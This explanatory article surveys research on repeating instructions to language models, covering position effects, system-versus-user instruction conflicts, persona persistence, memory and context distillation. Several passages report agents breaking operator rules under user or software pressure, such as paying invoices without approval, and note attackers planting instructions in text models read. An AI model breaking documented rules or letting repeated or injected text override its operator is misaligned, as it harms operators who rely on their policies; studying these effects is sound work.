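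Four versions of the same conversation are enough to separate the effect of a second copy from those of position and length, with a neutral sentence of the same length wherever the rule is missing:

| Version | At the start | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neutral sentence | Neutral sentence |
| Early | "Answer in French." | Neutral sentence |
| Late | Neutral sentence | "Answer in French." |
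| Both | "Answer in French." | "Answer in French." |

As an invented example, suppose the model answers in French 2% of the time with neither copy of the instruction, 60% with only the early copy, 80% with only the late copy and 82% with both. Someone who compared only the early-copy and both-copies results would attribute the 22-percentage-point gain to repetition, but 20 of those points come from position. The practical advice would be to move the instruction later, since repeating it adds only 2 points.

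Reminder studies often change several things at once. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) looked at formatting rules that models drop when the user adds another task. Its remedy puts the rule under a capitalised heading marked "IMPORTANT" and ends the prompt with a request to follow all the formatting instructions. If compliance improves, either change could be the reason. The closing request doesn't restate the rule, so it isn't a second copy of it.

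*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026) came closer to the four-way design. Seven models answered 300 medical questions with an instruction to work through eight steps, such as listing the facts and naming the best alternative diagnosis. The instruction appeared in the system message, before the question, after it, or in more than one of these places. A program checked whether each response completed all eight steps.

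| Where the instruction appeared | Responses with all eight steps |
|---|---|
| System message | 88.8% |
| Before the question | 92.6% |
| After the question | 89.3% |
| System message and before | 91.5% |
| System message and after | 94.5% |
| Before and after | 93.5% |
| All three | 93.2% |

On average, a second copy raised the rate from 90.2% to 93.2%. Moving a single copy from the system message to just before the question raised it slightly more, by 3.8 points. But using copies both in the system message and after the question beat either one alone by more than 5 points, so position alone can't explain the whole gain. Adding a third copy did not improve on the best pairs. Lavrenko did not pad the shorter prompts, so these comparisons don't control for input length.

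The extra copy changed the form of the responses more than their quality. Accuracy was 60.2% with either one copy or two. The share of responses that committed to an answer too early, which the instruction forbids, rose from 1.5% with one copy to 2.3% with two and 3.1% with three. Lavrenko also compared 30 pairs of responses in which the program had found an improvement, without knowing which response was which. Lavrenko saw no difference in 20 pairs and judged the response with two copies better in the other 10. Software that needs every heading in place might benefit from a change this small, but most readers would not notice it.

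Neutral padding can itself affect a model. Zhang and colleagues put a plain white image between two copies of a question about a picture. This raised MiniCPM-o 4.5's average score on reasoning tasks by 1.6 points over the two copies alone, more than a second copy of the real picture did. They argue that the extra positions give the model room to store and process information about the question. Blank spaces of the same length had a much smaller effect. A control that uses only one kind of padding could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of a second copy.

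A stricter control keeps all the repeated material and changes only its order. Zhang and colleagues compared the order picture, question, picture, question with the order picture, picture, question, question. Only the first order lets the model process the second picture with the question already in context. It scored higher in all three models, by 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2 points. The same control for text would compare passage, question, passage, question with passage, passage, question, question.

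## Whether repetition changes which instruction wins

In most reminder experiments, nothing else in the context contradicted the reminder. But when a company requests English in the system message and the user requests French, a chatbot can't follow both requests, and repeating one might change which it follows.

Developers intend the instruction hierarchy to settle such conflicts by the source of each instruction. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024. The system message ranks first, then the user, then the model's own earlier replies, and finally outside data such as tool results. By this ranking, the chatbot should answer in English whether the user asks for French once or ten times. The ranking also matters for security, because attackers can place their own instructions in the text that a model reads.

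### What it means for a source to have priority

Priority is a tendency that shows across many conflicts between instructions, while the probability of a word describes one token at one point in a text. A model gives the system message priority if it keeps following that message when the order, wording and subject of the conflict change. A single reply in French, for example, is weak evidence of priority, because the model might have followed the latest request or tend towards French anyway.

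Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separated these possibilities with 41 pairs of opposite instructions, such as "respond in JSON" and "respond in plain prose". They tested each pair both ways round, with either instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message. As a control, they put both instructions in the user's message. Their measure of the system message's authority is

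$$\text{authority} = S_{\text{separate}} - S_{\text{together}}$$

where $S_{\text{separate}}$ is the share of replies that follow the system message over the user, and $S_{\text{together}}$ is the comparable share when both instructions come from the user.

All eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when they didn't conflict. In conflicts, the authority of the system message ranged from +45 percentage points in Gemma 4 31B to −29 in Llama-3.1-8B. A negative score means moving an instruction into the system message made the model less likely to follow it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored +20.

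Developers train models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when instructions conflict. One method pairs a conflicting prompt with the answer the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. Another, called ISE, marks each token's vector with the role the token came from. VerIH uses reinforcement learning, with rewards that a program can check, to teach a model to reason about the conflict. IH-Challenge, a 2026 dataset for training frontier models, is also used for reinforcement learning.

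### The argument for repetition, in three premises

The idea that repeating an instruction raises its priority depends on three premises:

1. Each extra copy gives the instruction more influence on the reply.
2. When two instructions conflict, the model follows the one with more influence.
3. An instruction that wins because of extra copies has gained priority.

The claim about influence is partly right. Extra copies of a word can make it more probable, up to a plateau, and a second copy of an instruction can raise compliance by a few percentage points when no other instruction conflicts with it. These gains are uneven, and we can't infer from them what happens when instructions do conflict.

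If repetition changes which instruction a model follows in one conflict, that does not necessarily mean it has changed how the model ranks the sources of instructions. Suppose a company asks once for English, a user asks ten times for French, and the model answers in French. If the model now ranked users above the company, it should also follow a single user request that conflicts with the company's instructions on length or format. If it follows the user only on French, it has settled one conflict differently and its ranking of sources is the same as before.

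When instructions conflict, the available evidence suggests that an instruction's position often matters more than the number of times it appears. This complicates the claim that the instruction with more influence wins, which predicts that enough extra copies of an instruction should eventually make the model follow it.

### Position, role and label

Unlike a user message, a system message usually comes first, has its own role in the chat format, and often includes a label such as "Operator policy" in its text. In October 2026, Laddha and colleagues separated these three differences by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model. The instructions came from up to five sources: an operator's policy, a repository's configuration file, the user, a tool result, and a note saved from an earlier session. The policy and the configuration file shared the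 system message.

The study covered 12 Qwen models, each with reasoning on and off, and two gpt-oss models that always reason. This gave 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million replies. The table shows the range within each family, counting only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

| Conflict | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first of two lines wins when they share a message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
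| The first of the same two lines wins when each has its own message | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| The operator's line, placed first, beats a later line from another source | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

When the instructions were in one message, the first usually won in every model. Splitting them into separate messages lowered the first instruction's win rate by 20 to 61 percentage points. The later message then won most of the time on Qwen 3, while gpt-oss was close to even. Whether earlier or later text won therefore depended on the model and on whether the instructions shared a message.

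The task's position also mattered. On Qwen 3, the later instruction's advantage was 17 to 29 points smaller when both instructions came before the task than when the later one came after it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that an instruction after the task may look like a correction.

The model families differed most in how they treated the operator. In conflicts, Qwen 3 almost never followed an early operator policy, while gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to rank system and developer messages above the user's, followed it in most cases. Counting replies in which the model took no action, often because it asked a question, weakens the gpt-oss result. The 120-billion-parameter model then followed the policy in 51% of replies, and the smaller model in only 35%.

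To isolate the effect of the message role, Laddha and colleagues put the same labelled policy in either the system message or a user message. When the policy came last, the system role helped on gpt-oss, which followed the policy in about 88% of cases, compared with 54% to 63% when it was in a user message. But when the policy came first, the system role lowered the policy's success rate on Qwen by 5 to 38 points.

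In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, putting an early policy in the official role hurt it in all 26 configurations, including gpt-oss. The cause is uncertain because the move changed the policy's role and also placed it next to the tool definitions, which these models' chat formats put in the system or developer message.

Even on gpt-oss, the policy's authority depended on the surrounding text. When the policy was one sentence in a realistic operator prompt of about 200 words, and the rival instruction also appeared in realistic text, the policy's success rate fell from 76% to 46% in the smaller model and from 85% to 70% in the larger one.

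These results make it risky to generalise about the effect of an extra copy, because its position also matters. Repeating "answer in French" in a new message puts the request in a position that Qwen 3 tends to favour, while repeating it further down an existing message puts it where an instruction usually loses.

### When several sources ask for the same thing

The Agreement experiment by Laddha and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the number of requests. It used three to five sources but only two conflicting options, so some sources had to agree. The sources split 2–1, 2–2, 3–1, 3–2, or 4–1. The 80 groupings produced 3,240 trials per configuration, each with three replies.

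They first estimated the chance $p_s$ that each source *s* would win, using conflicts between pairs of sources. They then predicted the success of the larger side by adding up its members' chances:

$$P(\text{larger side wins}) = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{larger side}} p_s$$

The prediction assumes that agreement has no effect of its own. If the larger side wins more often than predicted, the model is giving extra weight to the agreement.

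The majority prediction scored between 68% and 69% in every configuration. A model that ignores the majority entirely would score about the same, so this result doesn't show that the model follows the majority. Suppose two of three sources specify French, the third specifies English, and the model always obeys the operator, which is one of the three. Any of the three could be the one that disagrees, and the operator is in the majority in two of those cases. The majority therefore wins 67% of the time, even though the number of sources on each side has no effect on the output.

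A model that always obeyed the last message, or chose one source at random, would produce the same figure. For splits of three against one, three against two and four against one, the figures are 75%, 60% and 80%. The average over all groupings is about 69%. A model that always followed the majority would score 100%.

The observed shares were close to the prediction, as these examples show.

| Configuration | Predicted | Observed |
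|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off (largest gain) | 68.5% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on (largest shortfall) | 68.5% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.5% | 67.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.5% | 68.0% |

Agreement helped reliably in 13 of the 26 configurations, by at most 7 points, and hurt slightly in two. It made no measurable difference on gpt-oss. In all eight Qwen models with 4 billion parameters or more, the benefit was smaller or absent with reasoning on. Reasoning may make a model less sensitive to how many instructions agree, although the two modes also used different sampling settings.

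This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that influence builds up with each request until one side outweighs the other. If it did, the larger side should have done much better than 69%. Most of these models seem to choose which instruction to follow largely by its source and position, with a small adjustment for how many others agree with it.

An extra request could still help because of its position. If a model favours the latest message, for instance, the extra request could replace a conflicting one as the latest. The Agreement results don't rule this out, because they average over many positions. They also test different sources that agree, not one source that repeats itself, and a model might give less weight to a repeated request from one user than to requests from several sources.

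### Asking twice also means asking later

As with reminders, a second request changes both the number of copies and the position of the latest one.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the instruction hierarchy, includes figures that help separate the two. In one task, the system message sets formatting rules for every reply, and the user may contradict them in an earlier turn, the current turn or both. The table gives average scores for six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The last row gives the same models' average score on a related task with only one user message.

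| Where the conversation contradicts the system's rules | Average score for following the rules |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 79.6 |
| In the earlier request and the model's reply to it | 59.5 |
| In the earlier turn and the current request | 17.7 |
| In the only user message | 28.3 |

An earlier contradiction of the system message lowered the score by 20 points, and a second one, in the current request, lowered it by another 42. Most of this drop comes from having a conflicting request in the current message rather than from repetition, since a single contradiction there was almost as damaging as two. The extra request accounts for roughly 10 points at most. The comparison is rough because the two tasks use different conversations.

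Some of those 10 points may come from the model imitating its own earlier reply, which broke the system message's rules. Liu and colleagues tested this on the same benchmark, where results were also worst when the user contradicted the system message in both turns. Compliance with the system message improved when they replaced the model's earlier replies with the neutral text "I understand. Let me help you with your request."

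It improved further with inserted answers that GPT-4o had written without the conflicting request in its prompt. The user contradicted the system prompt equally often in each version, so some of the apparent effect of asking twice must come from the reply in between.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues varied the number of earlier requests while keeping the final message and the model's replies the same.

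### Stricter wording and explicit rankings

People who repeat an instruction often make it sterner too. "Answer in French" becomes "Answer only in French, with no other language". IHEval shows how much this can matter without any repetition. On its text-generation tasks, stricter wording told the model to produce only the requested output and nothing else. The average scores for following the system message were:

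| | Mild user request | Strict user request |
|---|---|---|
| Mild system instruction | 28.3 | 10.4 |
| Strict system instruction | 50.6 | 24.5 |

The ranking of the sources was the same in all four cells, but the score varied almost fivefold. Researchers who repeat an instruction in stronger language could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the repetition.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, found a smaller and less consistent effect from emphasis. They gave six models from 2024 a rule in the system message and an opposite rule in the user's message. With short prompts, adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised the share of replies that followed only the system's rule from 47% to 64% for GPT-4o, from 14% to 32% for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 10% to 12% for Qwen2.5-7B.

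Repeating the task, such as writing a blog post about Japan, in both messages gave the system message more text in common with the user's request, but compliance with the system message's rule fell in five of the six models. It dropped from 47% to 31% in GPT-4o and rose only in GPT-4o mini, from 43% to 54%. The rule still appeared only once in the system message, so this is evidence about repeating the surrounding text, not the rule.

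Telling a model which rule to prioritize worked much better. Geng and colleagues labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model to follow Constraint 1 if the two conflicted. With this guidance in the system message, compliance reached 71% in GPT-4o, 76% in Llama-3.1-70B and 77% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gains were at least as large with the guidance in the user's message, so they did not depend on the system role's authority.

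Stating the hierarchy in general terms was less reliable. On IHEval, telling models to rank the system above the user did not noticeably improve results. A more forceful version used by Liu and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's score on single-turn conflicts from 28% to 49%, but its score on multi-turn conversations rose only from 26% to 28%. With the same version, Llama-3.1-8B's average score across both settings fell from 23% to 14%.

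The difference may be that Geng and colleagues identified the two conflicting rules. With a general ranking, the model has to detect the conflict and identify the source of each instruction. Laddha and colleagues gave every instruction a numbered priority, which removes most of that work. With these priorities and reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B followed the ranking in 98.5% of replies that followed either instruction, and in 87% of all usable replies.

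Apart from rank and wording, an instruction can also win because it matches what the model tends to write anyway. When Geng and colleagues put two conflicting rules in the user's message, every model tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals, and to write more than ten sentences rather than fewer than five.

### Pressure over several turns

There is some evidence that a model that has resisted one attempt to change its position may become more resistant to later ones, and some that it may give way after a few more.

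Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models recommend office suppliers. The system message contained an environmental regulation about certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers varied the regulation's wording, the fine it carried and what the employee said.

In two-turn conversations, recommendations that complied with the regulation under pressure in the first turn were more likely to stay compliant in the second than recommendations that had complied without pressure. One possible reason is that the first reply contains a refusal to bend the rule, which the model then imitates. This would mirror what Liu and colleagues found for replies that had already broken a rule.

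Selection could produce the same result, however. Suppose half the combinations of model and prompt are firm and comply 90% of the time under any conditions, while the other half comply 90% of the time without pressure and 10% with it. If the first turn has no pressure, the compliant replies come equally from both groups, and 50% of them will be followed by compliance under pressure in the second turn. If the first turn does have pressure, 90% of the compliant replies come from the firm group, and the figure rises to 82%, even though no combination has become firmer. Inserting the same compliant reply into both histories would separate the two explanations.

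The content of the pressure also mattered a lot. When the system message described the regulation in neutral terms with a small, unlikely fine, a single message from an employee mentioning a deadline brought compliance down to 9% or less in every model. Adding an order to follow all laws "regardless of user request" brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, but no other model got above 45%.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested pressure that comes from software instead of a person. Its agents had office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that lacked an approval. In one condition, the software told the agent at the start to finish the job and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Across 12 open models, this pressure raised the violation rate from 32% to 44% for rules in internal documents and from 5% to 9%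 for rules the user had stated directly.

Repeated orders can account for at most half of the added violations in these figures, because the other half happened before the software had sent any follow-up message. A repeated message also had little effect unless it told the agent to do something. In a further test, agents whose follow-ups contained only an automated notice broke the rule about as often as agents that received no follow-up.

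In 89% of sampled runs where the added pressure led an agent to break a documented rule, the agent had written the rule down before acting, so it had not forgotten the rule either. The agents usually gave the user's goal as their reason for going ahead.

### Signs inside the model of which side will win

Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal state which instruction it is about to follow. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The best one predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy on a test balanced between the two outcomes. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the messages and which instruction was in the system message reached 80%.

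Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, yet its state separates those cases from the ones where the user won. This doesn't show that the model represents which instruction should win, because its answer may already be determined by the last token, and the classifier may only be detecting that answer.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then averaged the directions that separated the two outcomes in four kinds of conflict, and added the result to the model's state at layer 12 while it wrote. Among coherent replies, the share that followed the system message rose from 13% to 53%, with no change to the prompt. A different direction separated the outcomes better at this layer but raised the share only to 16%, so a direction that predicts the outcome well does not always control it well. The intervention failed in two of the eight test cases.

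Liu and colleagues looked more directly at influence. They removed all the text from one source, recomputed the probabilities for the first word of the reply, and measured how far they moved. If *P* is the original set of probabilities and *Q* the set without that source, the influence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

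where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The result is zero if removing the source changes nothing.

In conflicts, the user's text often had more influence than the system's, even when the model obeyed the system. This counts against the premise that the instruction with more influence wins, at least on this measure of influence. But the user's text also contains the question, so removing it is bound to change the reply greatly. A better comparison would remove only the two conflicting instructions. Repeating one of them would then show whether repetition increases its influence and whether the extra influence determines which instruction the model follows.

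### What hierarchy training changes

The contrast between gpt-oss and Qwen suggests that training can give one source of instructions a priority that order alone does not. The two model families also differ in other ways, such as chat format, so comparisons within one model are more informative.

Liu and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a version trained using VerIH, and a Llama-3.1-8B model with one trained using ISE. They scored each model on how well it followed the higher-ranked instruction.

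| Model | Conflict in a single turn | Conflict over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with VerIH | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| Llama with ISE | 26.8% | 12.6% |

VerIH nearly doubled the score in both settings, and performance stayed about the same when instructions didn't conflict. ISE helped in single-turn conflicts but did worse than the untrained model in multi-turn ones. It also did much worse when the instructions agreed, so its low multi-turn score may partly reflect a weaker general ability to follow instructions.

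Training on a narrow set of conflicts may not be enough. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four types of conflict and tested it on two others. Results improved for some types but not others, even though training and testing used the same tasks.

Liu and colleagues also changed the outcome without any training. Their method repeats the influence measurement as the model writes. If a lower-ranked source has more influence than a higher-ranked one, the method shifts the logits towards what the model would write without the lower-ranked source. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score in conflicts from 23% to 51%, but roughly doubled the running time.

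Larger and newer models do not necessarily follow the hierarchy better. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored between 12% and 13% without special treatment. Among the more recent open models that Lee and colleagues put under pressure to finish their tasks, violation rates for documented rules ranged from 1% for GLM 5.3 to 90% for gpt-oss-120b.

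That last figure is striking because gpt-oss-120b gave the operator's policy more weight than any other model in the tests by Laddha and colleagues. It broke the same office rules in only 16% of runs when the user had stated them. Its training seems to protect instructions that arrive through the chat's official roles much more than rules it finds in a document. These experiments did not include the largest closed models, and the effect of adding copies to one side of a conflict has yet to be measured in them.

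## What remains after the context is gone

The effects described so far all occur while the repeated text is in the context. Some chatbot users believe that repeating a phrase often enough also affects later conversations. They usually argue that the model's behaviour changed as the user repeated the phrase, so the model learned something, and so it must have stored what it learned.

The first step is often true. The second is ambiguous, because "learned" can mean that the output now reflects earlier text, or that training has changed the weights. Write the probability of a reply *y* to a message *x* as

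$$P(y \mid C, x;\ \theta)$$

where *C* is the rest of the context and θ stands for the weights. A conversation adds text to *C*. Ordinary use of a model, called inference, never writes to θ, whether the phrase appears once or ten thousand times. A new conversation without the old text starts from $P(y \mid x;\ \theta)$, exactly as it would have if the first conversation had never taken place. The key-value cache is not a memory of past chats, so it doesn't change this.

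The third step therefore doesn't follow from the other two. People who notice something carrying over between chats may still be right, because the software around a model can save text and supply it in a later chat, and companies can train later models on users' conversations.

### Personas that seem to return

Some of the best-documented examples come from people who treat a general-purpose chatbot as a friend or partner. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 42,000 posts and comments from a Reddit community for such people, surveyed 43 of them and interviewed 13. When an update changed a companion's manner, some users tried to restore it with familiar phrases and codewords. They also wrote custom instructions and kept long records of the relationship. One person had saved their companion's description of itself and explained, "I keep that document in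 case I need to remind him".

In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, *How do your AI companions "come back" in new Chats?*, one user describes summoning a persona called Glyph with a ritual and a password. The user also keeps a "codex of laws" that sets out Glyph's identity, values and oaths.

There is no reason to doubt that these personas often reappear. But the ritual and the codex are text in the new context, and a model given a description of a loyal knight can write as one without any trace of earlier chats. A codeword alone carries less information, but its style can still suggest what kind of character should answer.

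In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Lopez tried several "seeds", prompts that users share online to call up mystical personas, and judged informally that about half of the attempts produced the intended kind of persona. If the persona depended on a trace left by one user's conversations, the same prompts should have little effect when anyone else uses them.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users also move companions between companies, using character summaries, exported chat logs, personality prompts and snapshots of saved memory. Conversations with ChatGPT can't have altered the weights of Claude or Grok, so a persona that survives the move must come from the transferred text.

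In the forum thread, a second user reports that their ChatGPT also chose the name Glyph. Two strangers could easily get the same name if the same model responds to similar conversations in similar ways. A private trace from one user's chats would not explain the match.

Model updates show the effect of the weights. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users in the study by Lee and colleagues found that their companions had changed, although the users still had the same phrases and documents. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), another study of the Reddit community, classified about 17% of the community's discussions as about updates and loss. Repeating a codeword can push a new model towards the old model's manner, but it can't restore the old weights.

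One user in the forum thread said that several companions had been replaced by what seemed like "a functional voice imitating them". The user kept writing to them and said that they slowly returned. More messages in the old style would make replies in that style more likely. OpenAI may also have changed the model again in the meantime, but we can't tell from the account whether it did.

A chatbot's own explanation is poor evidence on this question. The person who started the thread reported that their companion could "see the door" to a new chat but not get through it. The conversation already treated the companion as someone who moves between rooms, and the companion's reply continued that story. In *ChatGPT Persona. Non-standard interactions*, another forum thread, a user asked why a persona named Amber kept reappearing. Someone suggested more ordinary causes, a saved memory or custom instructions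 that the user had forgotten about.

Some people who write about persistent personas give a similar explanation. *Documenting Anchored Persona Reinforcement in Stateless Language Models* (2025), one user's account of a year with ChatGPT, attributes the persistence to repeated anchor phrases, memory features and conversation history that the platform feeds back to the model.

### A weight update that never takes place

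Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that adding a context affects a transformer's output in the same way as a particular change to its weights. The algebra is short and shows why the change doesn't last, though the result can sound like evidence that it does.

Take one layer and one position in the text. Let *a* be the attention output at that position without the context, and *a′* the output with it. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix *W*, so the context changes the result from *Wa* to *Wa′*. To get the same result without the context, the matrix would need a change Δ*W* that satisfies

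$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a'$$

As long as *a* isn't zero, the smallest change that works is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{T}}{\|a\|^2}$$

Multiplying this by *a* gives *W*(*a′* − *a*), because $a^{T}a = \|a\|^2$. Adding *Wa* then gives *Wa′*, as required. This simplified version leaves out the residual stream. When the residual stream is included, the equivalent change also adds a vector.

The computer never carries out this update. Dherin and colleagues say that the alternative computation is "never performed on the hardware". When the context is present, the model uses the original *W* with the input *a′*. When the context is removed, *a′* equals *a* and the formula gives a Δ*W* of zero, so there is nothing to undo.

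The equivalent update also differs from token to token within one conversation. As an invented example, let *W* be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Suppose the context changes the attention output at one token from (1, 0) to (1, 2), and at another from (0, 1) to (3, 1). The two updates are

$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

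Using the first update at the second token gives (0, 1), the same result as with no context. A single stored change would therefore not reproduce the context's effect at both tokens unless someone designed it to.

The result also holds for any context and any weights, even for an untrained network processing gibberish, so the existence of an equivalent update doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful.

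Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. In an attention-based model, the equivalent update changed less and less as the context grew. Extra copies of a phrase hardly change this update if they hardly change the attention output. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the original result to every position in the text, to later layers and to more realistic layer designs.

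Dherin and colleagues also show how the effect could be made to last. For one fixed context, they computed separate updates for up to 100 different inputs and found the single matrix that best fitted them. In a one-layer model, this "thought patch" also worked approximately for new inputs, and it improved as they used more inputs to compute it. However, someone has to calculate the patch and add it to the weights, which doesn't happen in an ordinary conversation.

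### How text can outlast a conversation

An effect can persist if someone or something saves the text, or if training changes the weights.

| Route | Where the information is kept | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A long chat or its summary | The context | Starting a new chat without it |
| Saved memory | The provider's storage, then the context | Deleting the memory and its sources, or turning memory off |
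| Training on conversations | The weights of a later model | Further training or a different model |
| Training in a prompt | The weights of the trained model | Further training or a different model |

In the simplest case, a long chat, the software supplies the earlier messages again for each reply, so a request for French on Monday can still affect an answer on Friday. If the software replaces old messages with a summary, a line such as "the user wants replies in French" can have the same effect after the original request is gone. Repeating the request might make it more likely to get into the summary, which would give the repetition a lasting effect without changing the model's weights.

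Saved memory can carry a user's preference from one chat to another. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT ten times to reply in French, and the next day it replies in French in a new chat. A saved note about the preference would be enough to explain this, even if the repetition had not trained the model. The note can also compete with other instructions in the new context.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this feature has changed. In 2024, ChatGPT saved individual notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats, and in 2026 it built a new memory system around that process. A phrase can therefore now reappear in later chats even if the user never asked ChatGPT to remember it.

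ChatGPT's memory isn't perfectly reliable. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the score for recalling facts in OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and the score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. A persona that depends on memory could therefore return in one chat but not in the next.

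ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. So if a persona reappears after a user deletes every chat about it, that doesn't show that the model retained anything.

In 2025, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, confirmed that Claude then started each conversation without a user profile and searched old chats only when the user asked. The same codeword could therefore seem to work in one conversation and not in another, depending on whether it triggered a search.

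Memory made chatbots more likely to agree with users who were wrong and to mirror users' political views, according to MIT and Penn State research described in the Columbia Journalism Review. The research compared chatbots with and without memory, using interactions from 38 people. A user could easily mistake these changes for the model having grown closer to them over time.

### When conversations become training data

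The memory page also describes how chats and remembered information can contribute to changes in the weights. If the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, OpenAI may use both from personal accounts to improve its models. Users can turn this setting off. By default, the company doesn't train on content from its business, enterprise, education or healthcare workspaces. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* confirms that the training material can include saved memories as well as chats.

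The setting allows the company to train on a conversation but doesn't guarantee that it will. If it does, the effect would appear only in a model trained afterwards, and everyone who used that model would get the same weights. Training on the conversation therefore can't explain a persona that returns for one person the next morning while the model version stays the same.

People can also put text into future training data by publishing it, since developers train models on public text. Lopez found many long manifestos, written by personas and posted by their users, that were openly intended to influence the next generation of models. This could work in principle, but Lopez's evidence doesn't show that any of the manifestos changed a later model.

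### Three presentations in training

Repetition has a much more lasting effect in training than in a prompt. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". Many of the texts were false or absurd. One made odd claims about hurricanes and ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion.

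After training on that text, a model completed "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The hurricane text was not in the prompt, so the effect came from a change in the weights. The researchers call this priming, but the priming described earlier requires the word to be in the context.

They measured it with sentence openings $T_j$ on the same theme as the keyword *k*, such as openings about colours for "vermilion":

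$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over } j \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid T_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid T_j)}$$

The models also used the keywords more often in the text they wrote. The effect was much weaker, but still present, when the openings had a different theme.

The best predictor of this spread was how surprising the keyword had been in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to spread, while those above it mostly did not. The pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. It was already clear after three presentations of a text, with 20 training steps between them.

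When Sun and colleagues put the same texts into a prompt instead of training the model on them, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker, although still visible for some keywords. So the spread that follows training differs from the effect of a prompt in more than how long it lasts.

Each training step used only eight examples, so even with just three presentations, the text made up about 1 in 160 of the examples. A single user's chat would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data. The experiment shows that a few repetitions in training can have a lasting and unexpected effect, but not that three repetitions in someone's conversations would affect the next version of ChatGPT.

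The wording of the texts mattered, as well as how often they were presented. Sun and colleagues rewrote the texts that had caused the most priming, adding intermediate ideas that made the keyword less surprising. This cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. This is good evidence that surprise is part of the cause, although they say they don't know the underlying mechanism.

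### Training a prompt into the weights

Developers sometimes want a prompt's effect to last without the prompt. Context distillation trains a "student" model to respond without the prompt as a "teacher" model does with it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use this procedure:

1. The student receives a question *x*, without the prompt *c*, and writes a response *y*.
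2. The teacher receives the prompt, the question and the student's response, and computes its own probabilities for each token of that response.
3. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The quantity that training reduces is the average difference over the tokens of the response:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(P_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

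Here *D* is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token *t*. The teacher can start as a copy of the student, so at first they differ only in their prompts.

Ye and colleagues tested this with a system prompt for medical questions. The table gives accuracy on 500 questions held out from training.

| Model | No prompt | Prompt in the context | Trained on the prompt, then used without it |
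|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
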